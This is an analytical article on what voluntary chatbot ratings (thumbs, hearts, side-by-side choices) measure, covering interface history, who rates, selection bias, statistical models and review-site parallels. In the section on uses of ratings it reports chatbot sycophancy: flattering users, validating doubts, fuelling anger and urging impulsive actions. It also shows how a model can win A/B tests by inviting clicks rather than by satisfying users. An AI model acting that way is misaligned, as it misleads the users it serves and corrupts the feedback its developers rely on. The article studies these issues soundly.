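# What voluntary chatbot user ratings actually measure

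## What chatbot ratings are and what they are supposed to measure

A chatbot rating is a user's optional judgment of one answer from a conversational AI system, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. In most products, users can rate an answer by clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down icon under it, but they usually don't. Companies use the ratings to compare versions of their models, and some have trained new models on them. Anyone who uses ratings in these ways assumes something about what they express, ranging from the modest (the user was pleased) to the very bold (the chatbot acted on what the user cares about in life).

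### The buttons

The buttons are a little older than ChatGPT. Users of BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot that Meta put online in August 2022, could mark any message with a thumb up or down and give a reason for a thumb down, according to *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023). *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) describes a similar pair of buttons in ChatGPT as of May 2023. Clicking either one opened a window for a written comment, with checkboxes based on the phrase "helpful, honest, and harmless", which developers often use as shorthand for a well-behaved assistant. By May 2024, a thumbs-down in ChatGPT opened a menu of ready-made reasons instead of the comment window. In the 2024 version of Google's Gemini help pages, the two icons are labeled "Good response" and "Bad response", and both the reason and the comment are optional.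 Of the 526 ChatGPT users whom Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed, many of them early adopters, 76% had clicked a thumb at least once and 29% had written a comment.

Users of Meta AI, Meta's current chatbot, can also react to a message with a heart, which Meta calls a Love Reaction. They press and hold the message, then pick the heart (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*).

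Other controls have users compare answers. In 2023, when a user regenerated an answer by having ChatGPT respond to the same message again, it asked whether the new answer was better, worse or the same. By May 2024 it sometimes showed two answers side by side and asked the user to choose. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates an answer against what the user hoped for, but a choice between two answers only ranks them, and both may be bad. *Stupid Feature*, a post on OpenAI's forum, complains that the question "Which response do you prefer?" appeared when both answers were wrong. OpenAI also keeps changing the controls. In *Where are options for choosing better answers in ChatGPT?*, a forum reply to ZhurinovBeket explains that a "Try again" icon has replaced the older Regenerate button and that the new answer now overwrites the old one. Stored ratings from 2023 and 2026 may therefore be replies to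 different questions.

Thumbs, hearts and answers to comparison questions are explicit ratings, in which users deliberately judge an answer. Companies also log implicit signals, such as regenerating an answer, rewording the question or leaving, and treat them as judgments even though users did not intend them that way. Han and colleagues classify the heart as "implicit" feedback, which is confusing because users who hold down a message and select a heart clearly mean to react to it.

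### What the company keeps

Han and colleagues represent the click as a function that takes a conversation and a response and returns 1 or 0. Each example in their data contains up to ten turns of earlier conversation, the user's latest message, the chatbot's answer, and the label. The label is 1 whether the user pressed the heart because the answer was correct, because it was kind, or because it was time to say goodbye. A 0 is even more ambiguous, because their formal definition treats it as negative feedback, but in the data set they gave it to every answer without a heart, including those that users hated, barely noticed, or liked but didn't mark.

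The company usually keeps a great deal of text along with that one-bit rating. Under OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, a thumbs up or down allows OpenAI to train on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out of training. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* sets out similar terms for consumer accounts. Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years, removes the link to the user's identity before using it, and promises not to combine the feedback with the user's other conversations. This is good for privacy, but if a user rates some advice on Monday and reports in a new chat on Friday that it failed, the rating stays separate from the report. If a user has turned off the saving of activity and then sends feedback, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* allows the company to collect the last 24 hours of that user's chats along with it, pass them to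 trained reviewers, and keep what they review for up to three years.

At least one product does the opposite. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, sometimes asks "How is Claude doing this session?" and, according to Anthropic's *Data usage*, records only the rating, not the conversation. Anthropic calls the survey "a simple product satisfaction metric". The company can track the average rating, but it cannot tell from these records which answers changed it.

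### Volunteers and paid annotators

Companies also pay people to judge responses. In *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, a worker at GlobalLogic, a Google contractor, describes how she does this job. She sees two responses to a prompt, which may be from a real user or synthetic. She picks the response that fits the guidelines better, then rates it for violations.

Volunteers choose whether to rate at all, while annotators work through the prompts they are given. GlobalLogic used to tell its raters to skip prompts for which they lacked "critical expertise", but in late 2024 it told them to stop skipping these and instead rate the parts they understood and add a note, according to Android Authority's account of TechCrunch's reporting. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* lists two remaining exceptions: prompts missing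 a lot of information, and harmful content that requires a special consent form. A rule like this nearly eliminates the gaps that voluntary rating leaves, but some ratings may come from people who don't understand the question.

Users and annotators also judge responses by different standards. Han and colleagues base their case for user ratings on this difference, arguing that annotators who follow guidelines supply preferences "defined by researchers" and may miss what ordinary users want. They have a point, but guidelines can ask annotators to assess things that users are often badly placed to judge. Google asks its reviewers whether a response was inaccurate or harmful, and someone who asked a question because she did not know the answer will have trouble judging whether the response is accurate.

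Users and annotators do disagree in practice. *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (2026) examined conversations with an assistant for cooking and home repairs, which users had scored from 1 to 5. When the scores were grouped into negative and positive, annotators agreed with one another 80% of the time and with the original users 61% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.59 among annotators and 0.22 between annotators and users. The annotators all had the same outside view of a finished transcript, while only the users knew how the meal or repair turned out, so the lower agreement with users doesn't necessarily mean that they were careless.

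### Two uses of a rating

The first use is as a training signal. In reinforcement learning, a chatbot writes answers, a program scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. Real users cannot score all these answers, so developers first train a separate model, called a reward model, to predict the rating or preference a person would give, and use its score instead. Han and colleagues built one from a million examples, over-sampling the rare hearts until they made up a tenth of the data. Their model, P[Love], takes a conversation and an answer and returns the probability of a heart. During training, the chatbot wrote four candidate answers at a time, and the procedure learned from the one it selected. It also used two reward models based on annotators' judgements, one for helpfulness and one for safety, and gave each of the three its own weight. *Rewarding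 Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) instead derives its labels from star ratings, regenerations, and whether the user continued the conversation.

The second use is as a metric in an A/B test, an experiment in which a company gives randomly chosen users different versions of a product and compares the results. The heart rate for a version is the share of its answers that receive a heart, and the result of the test is the difference between two versions' rates. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a difference larger than chance would produce must come from the versions. The test doesn't show why the rates differ. The answers may have improved, or they may have become more inviting to click on. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists thumbs ratings among the figures the company checks in small A/B tests before a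 release, along with side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

The best-known worry about both uses is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. OpenAI wrote that post after withdrawing an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025, and described sycophancy as including validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions, as well as giving compliments.

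Agreement alone is not flattery, since a user who is right should be told so. This matters for the common claim that training chatbots on people's preferences teaches them to flatter. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of human preferences between answers and found that the preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences were often in cases where agreement was appropriate. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), participants who did not know which chatbot they had used liked a deliberately more sycophantic one slightly less than the ordinary one, if there was any difference. That study tested only flattery beyond what the ordinary chatbot already gives, and neither paper tested thumbs ratings that people volunteer while using a chatbot for their own purposes. Still, the two papers are reason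 enough to treat "users liked it" and "it flattered them" as separate claims.

### Three things a click could stand for

Suppose a woman who plans to open a café asks a chatbot to review her business plan. The chatbot answers that, at the rent in her plan, she would have to sell about twice as many coffees as the street could support. She has already told her friends about the café, and the answer leaves her deflated and annoyed. If she rates the answer at all, she clicks the thumbs-down. Her momentary satisfaction, meaning how pleased she is with the answer as she reads it, is low.

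A year later she still has her savings, and she has watched another café fail at the same address. If asked now, she would say the chatbot gave her the best advice she received. This is her considered endorsement, which means the judgement a user would make later, knowing the consequences and having thought about it. If the chatbot had praised the plan, she would probably have clicked thumbs-up and later regretted it. In either case, she could not have gone back to change her rating in the ChatGPT interface that Cooper and Zafiroglu studied.

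Her two verdicts on the warning, annoyed at first and grateful later, don't reveal her values. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) follows the psychologist Shalom Schwartz in defining values as guiding principles that hold across situations, by which a person judges particular wants and actions. Suppose this woman cares most, at work and elsewhere, about answering to nobody. She may be thoroughly grateful for the warning and still open a café on a cheaper street, at some risk to her savings. Her gratitude would not mean that she puts financial security first. A more cautious person could have given the same two verdicts out of quite different principles. The paper adds that each person has to discover their own values, which suggests that she might not have been able to state hers even if the chatbot had asked.

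The companies recognise at least the gap between liking an answer in the moment and finding it useful in the long term. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI promised to get better at measuring long-term usefulness, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment". In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its model to behave, the company accepts reliance on Claude that users "would endorse on reflection". These are aims, however, and users give a thumbs up or down within seconds or minutes of getting an answer.

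### Proxies and validity

A proxy is something that people measure in place of the thing they care about. Han and colleagues call hearts "practical proxies" and say that they do not claim to optimise users' true satisfaction. A proxy is valid if it tracks what the people using it say it tracks, so the same measure can be valid for one purpose and useless for another.

Han and colleagues tested the heart rating in several ways. New users whose share of hearts was ten percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of being active in their second week. The same difference in thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. This is some evidence that hearts reflect satisfaction, though people who arrive enthusiastic may both press hearts and return, and returning is itself only a proxy for satisfaction. Han and colleagues also checked P[Love] against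 ten earlier versions of the chatbot, and its average scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in the rate of hearts recorded in A/B tests. This is strong evidence that P[Love] can forecast hearts, but it doesn't show what hearts measure. P[Love] was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, and Han and colleagues warn that on its own it would mostly capture positive tone.

An honest rating can still be misleading if the question is ambiguous. In *Reinforcement learning by feedback improvement suggestion*, a developer on OpenAI's forum pointed out that ChatGPT asked users whether a regenerated answer was better even when the first had failed because of a network error. A user might then answer about speed or about content. In *Enhancing ChatGPT Feedback Accuracy*, another user asked for an extra button to report that the first reply had never loaded.

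A claim about users comes several steps after the chatbot's answer. Someone reads the answer, reacts to it and either clicks or doesn't, then the company stores any click and somebody interprets it. The café owner's opinion could be lost or distorted at any of these steps. She may skim the answer and miss the flaw. If she takes it in, her reaction mixes disappointment at the news with a judgement of the answer. She may well close the window without clicking because, as *UXBench* (2026) observes, giving feedback does almost nothing to help with the task at hand. If she does click thumbs-down, the company stores a negative mark without a reason. Months later, an analyst might add it to a few thousand others and conclude that a gentler chatbot would better serve people who ask about their business plans.

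## Who rates, and which conversations get rated

A rating reaches the company's records only if the user is someone who rates at all, chooses to rate in this conversation, and picks out one particular answer. Together these three filters determine the response propensity, the probability that a given user rates a given answer. Published rates often describe different filters, so a company could truthfully report both that a third of its users give ratings and that hardly any of its answers receive one.

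### Rates and their denominators

*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* gives the fullest figures, which are for Meta's research chatbot BlenderBot 3. Between August and November 2022, 31% of the chatbot's users rated at least one message, and 19% of conversations contained a rating. But users gave a thumbs-up to only 2.3% of the bot's messages and a thumbs-down to about 2.2%. The share of messages rated was lower because an average conversation contained twelve bot messages, and people who rated one usually left most of the others unrated.

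The ratings were also clustered. Users left roughly 123,000 of them in about 43,000 conversations, or nearly three per rated conversation. If the same number had been spread randomly across messages, and all conversations were equally long, around 40% of conversations would have contained at least one rating. Uneven lengths would lower that share somewhat, but it would still be well above the actual 19%. An analyst who treats the ratings as 123,000 independent opinions will therefore be overconfident. The sample is also limited to American adults who agreed to share their chats for research.

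*Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) found much lower rates in Cider Chat, a programming assistant that Google's own developers use. It sampled 372 people who had each made more than ten requests over nine weeks in spring 2025. They sent about 36,000 messages in 6,300 conversations, and rated about 200 replies (0.6%) in about 120 conversations (2%). The paper doesn't report how many people gave those ratings, but it was at most about 120 (32% of the sample), and probably a good deal fewer, since keen raters tend to rate more than once.

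Han and colleagues report that about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages on Meta AI receive a heart. They don't say how many users or conversations those hearts come from.

| Product and type of rating | Users who ever rated | Conversations with a rating | Chatbot messages with a rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 3, thumb up or down | 31% | 19% | about 4.5% |
| Google's Cider Chat, thumb up or down | at most 32% | 2% | 0.6% |
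| Meta AI, heart only | unknown | unknown | about 0.1% |

These figures don't show that people lost interest in rating after 2022, because the products differ in many ways. BlenderBot 3's users had come to try out a research demo, while Google's developers were trying to get their work done, and Nam and colleagues attribute the low rate to users' lack of motivation to interrupt their work. A heart is also a warmer reaction than a thumb and takes more effort to send. The figures don't show how much each difference matters.

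Asking people directly for feedback can greatly increase how often they give it. *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026) describes a trial in which researchers requested feedback after each completed analysis, and participants sent 96 submissions for 111 conversations. Because one analysis could take several conversations, the resulting 86.5% isn't a true response rate, and the paper treats it as a cautious lower estimate. People who have joined a trial are more willing to give feedback than the general public, but the contrast suggests that users rarely rate chatbots partly because of how companies ask.

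### The people who rate

Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023. They posted the survey on their own social media accounts, on forums for AI developers and ChatGPT users, and on a ChatGPT Discord server. They also recruited paid participants through Prolific, a research recruitment platform, after screening them with two questions about whether they used chatbots and had submitted feedback. Overall, 84% of respondents had used at least one of ChatGPT's feedback controls. That figure reflects how Cooper and Zafiroglu recruited respondents more than how ChatGPT users behave in general, and they state that their sample doesn't statistically represent any group.

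Over three quarters of the respondents were between 18 and 34, and 63% were men, but this may reflect ChatGPT's users at the time, who were also disproportionately young and male. Within the sample, neither age nor gender was significantly associated with having used the thumbs. Frequency of use was, but only weakly (Cramér's V was 0.17, on a scale from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one). The association may exist because people who use ChatGPT every day have had more chances to click, rather than because they are more inclined to rate.

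The strongest association in the survey, at 0.32, was between using the thumbs and rating regenerated answers. Some people may have a habit of rating, whichever control the company offers. Respondents who had used AI or data science tools before ChatGPT were more likely to have written a comment, but no more likely to have clicked a thumb.

Of the 400 respondents who had used the thumbs, 53% said they did so at least half the times they used ChatGPT, and 6% said every time. These rates are much higher than that of Google's developers, who left a rating in one conversation out of fifty. The respondents may have been unusually keen to give ratings, or they may have overestimated how often they did. Cooper and Zafiroglu had no access to OpenAI's logs, so they couldn't check the answers.

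Cooper and Zafiroglu asked 78 people who had not submitted feedback for their reason. Twenty-seven hadn't known about the option, 21 lacked the time or interest, and 17 were satisfied and saw no need. Only one was dissatisfied but doubted that feedback would lead to improvements. The survey shows that some users don't know the buttons exist and that some satisfied users don't rate, but it is weaker evidence of how common these reasons are. People who had given up on ChatGPT altogether were unlikely to take it, so we can't safely conclude that a third of all non-raters are unaware of the buttons, or that hardly any have given up out of dissatisfaction.

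The user population has also changed. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT by July 2025, that the early gender gap had narrowed dramatically, and that use was growing faster in lower-income countries. A profile of raters from May 2023 is therefore a poor guide to who rates now, even if it was accurate then.

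There is much less evidence about language and country. Cooper and Zafiroglu found no significant link between region and use of the thumbs, but a moderate one between region and written comments. Over half of their respondents lived in continental Europe and fewer than 2% in Asia, and everyone they recruited through Prolific reported fluent English. They asked which languages people spoke daily but did not test whether this affected rating. Among the 118 respondents who reported a barrier to using ChatGPT or sending feedback, language and internet connection were the most common problems, which is a reason to suspect that some groups are missing. Companies could use their own logs to compare the share of answers that users rate in each language.

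### The conversations and answers they choose

Even a perfectly representative group of raters could choose unrepresentative conversations to rate. *Who's in Charge?* provides some evidence that this happens. Sharma and colleagues were looking for signs that Claude might distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. To reduce computation, they first used a small AI model to discard conversations unlikely to be relevant. It kept 7% of 1.5 million randomly sampled conversations from one week in December 2025. In a test on 5,000 conversations from their collection of thumbs ratings, it kept 22%.

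The conversations with the greatest potential for such distortion were concentrated in personal subjects such as relationships, lifestyle and health. The threefold difference therefore suggests that users are more inclined to rate personal conversations than, say, requests to fix a spreadsheet. But the rated conversations may also come from different months and versions of Claude, and longer conversations may be more likely both to pass the screening and to be rated. Still, Han and colleagues found a similar pattern on Meta AI, where hearts clustered in emotional bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing.

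Trends in rated conversations are hard to interpret because the mix of people who give ratings may change. Sharma and colleagues found that the share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but they caution that a change in who gives feedback could be one explanation. If more people who confide in Claude start using the thumbs buttons, the share can rise even if Claude's behavior stays the same.

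Product design also affects the choice. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, inspected 40 products with generative AI features and found that 32 asked for feedback. These almost always invited negative feedback but invited positive feedback much less often or in less detail. Some accepted both kinds on the web and only negative feedback on a phone. The positivity rate (the share of ratings that are positive) could then be lower among phone users even if they were just as happy as web users.

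Frik and colleagues also tested a prototype feedback tool with 13 American eBay users, who imagined having a problem with one of eBay's AI features and showed how they would report it. All of them noticed thumbs placed below the AI's output, but they disagreed about whether a thumb would rate that output or the whole feature. Some who imagined a serious harm or a technical fault at first looked for a reporting option in a menu or a way to contact customer support instead of using the thumbs. A test with 13 people and imagined problems can't establish how common this is, but it raises the worrying possibility that counting thumbs-downs misses some of a chatbot's worst answers.

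Whether users give feedback also depends on the point they have reached in a conversation. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) examined the feedback that people type to chatbots in two public collections of conversations, LMSYS and WildChat. Later messages often contained negative feedback, while positive feedback was rare. Feedback was concentrated towards the end of conversations in LMSYS and spread more evenly in WildChat. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) found positive feedback in only 1.25% of user messages and explains that satisfied users often end the conversation. According to Han and colleagues, users who do stay to send a heart often mean it as a warm goodbye. A good answer in the middle of a long task may get no reaction because the user moves on to the next step.

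### Why users explain so little

Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, studied why people give chatbots so little useful feedback. (The first author is Nikhil Sharma, not the Mrinank Sharma of *Who's in Charge?*.) They focused more on what users write during a conversation, such as corrections and complaints, than on button clicks. Written feedback is uncommon too. An earlier analysis they cite found it in only 3.89% of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations, and much of it was as vague as "wrong".

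They began by interviewing 16 people. Eleven were experienced users from technology companies and universities, and five had little experience with complex tasks, including school teachers and retired people. They then analysed the interviews using the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims for cooperative conversation, which ask speakers to be relevant, truthful, clear and suitably informative. From this they derived four barriers, each with a part played by the chatbot and a part played by the user:

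- Common ground: the chatbot drifts away from the task, and the user restarts the chat or does the work alone.
- Verifiability: the chatbot makes things up, and the user, who finds checking laborious, accepts the answer on a quick look.
- Communication: the chatbot doesn't ask what the user means, and the user can't put the problem into words.
- Informativeness: the chatbot does too much or too little, and the user replies with something like "try again".

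A thumbs-down button lets users reject an answer without having to put the problem into words. But it doesn't help users who can't tell whether the answer is true, and those who abandon the conversation may never click it. Several of the inexperienced users hadn't realised they could give feedback, and one said that ChatGPT had never asked for it.

The team then built FeedbackGPT, a version of the ChatGPT interface with extra tools. Users could highlight a passage and comment on it, undo a step, compare two answers side by side, or open a panel where the model generated questions to help them make a vague complaint more specific. Twenty people each did one writing task with FeedbackGPT and another with ordinary ChatGPT, spending at least 20 minutes on each. The researchers coded every message in which a participant evaluated or corrected the chatbot's work.

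With FeedbackGPT, the share of these messages that referred to the goal of the task rose from 32% to 58%, and the share that specified what to change rose from 66% to 91%. The share that was clearly worded rose from 78% to 85%, but with so few participants this could easily have been chance. The average message grew from 242 to 585 characters, though some of the increase may come from the highlighted passage that FeedbackGPT attached to each comment. The team uses length to measure "progressive" feedback, meaning feedback that continues over time, but a message can be long without being part of a sustained exchange.

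Participants did not rate their output or productivity noticeably higher with FeedbackGPT, and nine of the 20 felt that the burden of giving the right feedback still fell on them. All 20 had volunteered through mailing lists and internal channels at technology companies and universities, so they were probably more patient than most users. The experiment shows that an interface can change what people express about an answer, even when the people and the underlying model stay the same. It does not show whether better tools would also bring in people who never give feedback, because everyone who took part had agreed to work with the chatbot for an hour.

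### What people mean by a click

Suppose the café owner does click thumbs-down on the warning about her business plan. She may be angry about the news, want a gentler tone next time, or want OpenAI to know that the chatbot forgot about summer tourists. Only the last complaint would justify correcting the chatbot's reasoning.

Some people click a rating to say thank you. A heart on the last message of a conversation is probably often a thank-you, and it may be for advice given ten messages earlier. A reward model trained on these ratings would still treat the heart as a rating of the goodbye message.

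Other users rate to punish. One of the eBay users wanted a way to withdraw feedback sent "in the heat of the moment", and one person interviewed for *Feedback by Design* described yelling at the chatbot three or four times before starting a new chat. An angry user's thumbs-down may reflect a series of failed answers, and the one that receives it might even be the best of them.

A user may also rate answers in the hope of steering the chatbot. Frik and colleagues found that most of the products they examined didn't indicate what happens to feedback, including whether it changes the model for everyone or only adjusts results for the person who sent it. A user who expects a personal adjustment has good reason to mark down an accurate answer for being longer than she likes, but she might not do so if she thinks she is rating on behalf of all users. The wording of the buttons rarely makes clear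 whether the company wants users to rate for themselves or for everyone.

In Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey, the motive people chose most often was to "contribute to AI development". Commenting on a particular use came next, followed by reporting bugs and suggesting features, and social or ethical concerns came last among the listed options. People who want to help the developer may report an error that didn't affect them and ignore many good answers, because they choose the cases they think the company can learn from. Their clicks would then be a poor measure of how satisfied they are. But Cooper and Zafiroglu asked only the 152 respondents who had written comments, and people who write to a developer are presumably more public-spirited than those who just click. How common each motive is among people who only click is unknown.

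Finally, some users are testing the chatbot or trying to make it misbehave. The BlenderBot 3 researchers labelled a conversation adversarial if an automatic safety filter flagged more than 5% of its messages, a cut-off they admit is fairly arbitrary. About a quarter of conversations met it. Users in these conversations rated 3.1% of the bot's messages, compared with 5.0% in the others, and the gap was larger for thumbs-ups than for thumbs-downs. Paid annotators were also less likely to agree that the messages these users liked were good. A user who is trying to make a chatbot say something outrageous may give it a thumbs-up for doing so.

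## Why voluntary ratings over-represent strong reactions

Rating an answer takes some effort, so users who find the answer adequate have little reason to bother. Users who are delighted or furious may be more likely to rate it. A company that looks only at the ratings will therefore learn mostly about strong reactions, even if most of its users' reactions are mild.

### The threshold model

Suppose a number x represents a reader's reaction to an answer. It is positive if she is pleased, negative if she is displeased, and further from zero the more strongly she feels. Let c be the effort of clicking, measured on the same scale. In the threshold model, she clicks thumbs-up if x is greater than c, clicks thumbs-down if x is less than −c, and otherwise does nothing.

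Suppose, as an invented example, that reactions follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, so 69% of them are positive. If c, the strength a reaction must exceed before a reader clicks, is 2, then 6.7% of readers click thumbs-up and 0.6% click thumbs-down. About 7% of answers get a rating, and 91% of those ratings are positive, even though every rater is honest and both buttons take the same effort. The ratings overstate the share of positive reactions because a bell curve thins out quickly towards its ends. Pleased readers outnumber displeased ones by about two to one overall, but by more than ten to one among those who feel strongly enough to click.

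Lowering the threshold c to 1 reduces the positivity rate to 82%. If the mean reaction were −0.5 and c were 2, 31% of reactions would be positive but only 9% of ratings would be. When the threshold is the same for positive and negative reactions, ratings exaggerate the share of whichever is more common.

The two thresholds may differ, however, because many products invite complaints more readily than praise. If a displeasure of 1 is enough for a thumbs-down but a thumbs-up still takes a pleasure of 2, then 6.7% of readers click each button. The positivity rate is then 50%, compared with 91% in the first example, even though the readers and the answers are the same.

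Real users don't share a single threshold. Some rate out of habit, and the same person may rate on a quiet day but not on a busy one. The model is still useful if we assume only that people are more likely to rate when they feel more strongly.

Forgetting, as well as effort, may explain extreme ratings. *Extremity Bias in Online Reviews* (Brandes, Godes and Mayzlin, 2019) compares the usual explanations, such as a greater benefit from posting an extreme review, with the possibility that people forget an unremarkable purchase before they review it. Forgetting probably matters less for chatbots, where the rating buttons are right under the answer, but it could matter if a company asked about a conversation a week later.

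### Unequal chances of rating

The problem is easier to analyse if we set aside the strength of reactions and divide readers into the satisfied and the dissatisfied. Let q be the true share who are satisfied, r+ the probability that a satisfied reader rates, and r− the probability that a dissatisfied one does. Assume that satisfied raters always click thumbs-up and dissatisfied ones always click thumbs-down. Then a share q × r+ of all answers gets a thumbs-up and a share (1 − q) × r− gets a thumbs-down, so the positivity rate is

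p = q r+ / (q r+ + (1 − q) r−)

The same relationship is simpler in terms of odds, meaning the positive share divided by the negative share:

q / (1 − q) = p / (1 − p) × r− / r+

Suppose 75% of a chatbot's ratings are positive, a ratio of 3 to 1. The share of all users who are satisfied could be higher or lower, depending on who chooses to rate. If satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to rate, 75% of users are satisfied. If dissatisfied users are three times as likely to rate, the ratio among all users is 9 to 1, and 90% are satisfied. If they are a third as likely, the ratio is 1 to 1, and 50% are satisfied.

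The threshold model describes one way these propensities can differ. In the first example, clicking took the same effort for all readers, but 9.7% of pleased readers clicked and only 2.0% of displeased readers did, because a larger share of the pleased readers felt strongly.

Collecting more ratings doesn't solve this. Morandi and Viswanathan point out in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) that the company has two equations and three unknowns. It can count the thumbs-up and thumbs-down per answer, but it needs q, r+ and r−. Another million clicks would make the two counts more precise, but infinitely many combinations of the three unknowns would still fit them.

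The positivity rate can rank two models in the wrong order. Suppose a company gives similar users 10,000 answers from each of two models. Model A satisfies 90% of them, with r+ at 1% and r− at 4%. Model B satisfies 85%, with r+ at 2% and r− at 4%.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied readers | 9,000 | 8,500 |
| Thumbs-up | 90 | 170 |
| Dissatisfied readers | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Thumbs-down | 40 | 60 |
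| Positivity rate | 69% | 74% |

Model B wins because its satisfied readers are twice as likely to click. Maybe it ends its answers with a friendly line that makes people want to thank it. Assigning users to the models at random doesn't help, because the models themselves cause the difference in clicking.

### Songs, books and restaurants

Researchers studied these effects in older rating systems long before chatbots had rating buttons. Hu, Pavlou and Zhang investigated when an average rating reflects a product's quality, given that people choose whether to leave a review. Product reviews often have a J-shaped distribution, with many five-star ratings, some one-star ratings and few in between. On Amazon in 2005, between 72% and 78% of the ratings for books, DVDs and videos had four or five stars. In an experiment, all participants had to review the same music CD, whether or not they would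 have bought it. Most gave it a middling rating, and only 3% chose five stars and 7% chose one, but the distribution of the CD's ratings on Amazon was J-shaped.

Amazon differed from the experiment in two ways. Most Amazon customers had bought the CD because they expected to like it, and those who then felt lukewarm may not have bothered to write a review. Only the second difference resembles the threshold model.

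In *The polarity of online reviews*, Schoenmueller, Netzer and Stahl (2020) separated the effect of choosing what to review from the effect of choosing what to visit or read. They ran two experiments with 307 students, who all reviewed restaurants they had chosen to visit or books they had chosen to read. Some had to review the most recent one. Others reviewed one they had reviewed before or, if they had never written a review, the one they would be most likely to review. Ratings of the most recent experience peaked at four stars, but when students could choose what to review, ratings clustered at the ends of the scale.

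Schoenmueller and colleagues also collected more than 280 million reviews from 25 platforms. One- and five-star ratings (or their equivalents on longer scales) were over-represented on more than two-thirds of the platforms. These extreme ratings were less common on platforms where the typical reviewer rates many things, such as the film site MovieLens. On Yelp, too, infrequent reviewers gave one or five stars 57% of the time, compared with 36% for frequent reviewers of the same restaurants. But frequent reviewers may be more moderate people, so the experiments are better evidence that choosing what to review causes the extreme ratings.

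This selection can make an average rating less informative as well as too high. Across 150 films, average ratings correlated with critics' scores at 0.79 on IMDb, where reviewers had written an average of 367 reviews each, and at 0.37 on Amazon, where they had written an average of four. The sites differ in other ways, including their audiences and rating scales, so selection may explain only part of the gap.

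The most direct comparison between ratings people chose to give and ratings they were asked to give comes from music. *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012) studied users of Yahoo's LaunchCast radio service in 2006. Listeners could rate any song as it played. The researchers then asked each participant to rate ten songs drawn at random from a list of 1,000. Among the 5,400 participants who had already rated at least ten songs on the list, four- and five-star ratings were many times rarer for the random songs than for the songs they had chosen to rate.

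Some of that difference comes from what people heard, because listeners on the radio service could steer their stations towards music they liked. But people did not seem to use the scale differently in the study. About 1,700 of the study's ratings were for songs that the same person had already rated on the radio service, and the two sets of ratings agreed well.

Marlin and colleagues also asked people how often they rated songs that they loved, liked, felt neutral about, disliked or hated. The share who answered "very often" was 94% for songs they loved, 78% for songs they hated and 37% for songs that left them neutral. This fits the threshold model, with a tilt towards praise. However, the respondents were describing their own habits, and they had volunteered for a study about rating songs.

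Statisticians classify missing data by what makes it missing. Ratings are missing completely at random if the chance that a rating is missing is unrelated to anyone's opinions. They are missing at random if that chance depends only on information the analyst has. For example, if people rate less often on phones and the company records the device, it can adjust for the difference. Ratings are missing not at random if, even given that information, the chance depends on the missing opinion itself. If people don't rate an answer because it bored them, the company can't adjust in the same way, because it doesn't have their opinions.

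### Do chatbot ratings follow the same pattern?

A thumbs button has no middle option, so the ratings can't form a J-shaped distribution. A user who found an answer slightly useful and one who found it extremely useful leave the same thumbs-up, so we can't tell from these ratings alone whether users felt strongly. To find out, a company could ask a random sample of users how they felt about an answer on a five-point scale, then check which of them had also clicked a thumb. There doesn't seem to be a published study that does this for a general-purpose chatbot, or one that compares volunteered with solicited ratings of the same chatbot's answers.

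A similar pattern is still likely, because users gain little by rating answers and rate few of them. But chatbots differ from shops in ways that could change whether positive or negative reactions are over-represented. Chatbot users choose only the question, whereas shoppers read about a product before choosing it. Shop reviews are also public and may be meant to help other customers, while only the company sees a chatbot user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

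The positivity rate also varies widely between chatbots. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* reports a rate of 48% or 51% for BlenderBot 3, depending on the table. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma and colleagues found rates of 73% to 76% in two months of Claude data from late 2024. Claude was a much better chatbot, which may well explain the difference, but we can't tell from these rates how much more its users liked it. Paid annotators judged about 83% of BlenderBot 3's messages to be good. If its users agreed, the odds formula implies that dissatisfied users were about five times as likely to rate as satisfied ones.

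Ratings of customer support chats seem to over-represent satisfied customers instead. *Positivity Bias in Customer Satisfaction Ratings* (Park, Cha and Rhim, 2018) analysed about 167,000 conversations between Samsung's customers and its human support agents. Samsung asked customers to rate each chat from one to five stars when it ended, but only 16.2% did. Of those, 45% gave five stars, 14% gave one star, and 79.7% gave at least three. The researchers trained a neural network on the rated chats to recognise dissatisfied customers from what was said and the length of pauses. It classified only 45.5% of the customers in the unrated chats as neutral or satisfied.

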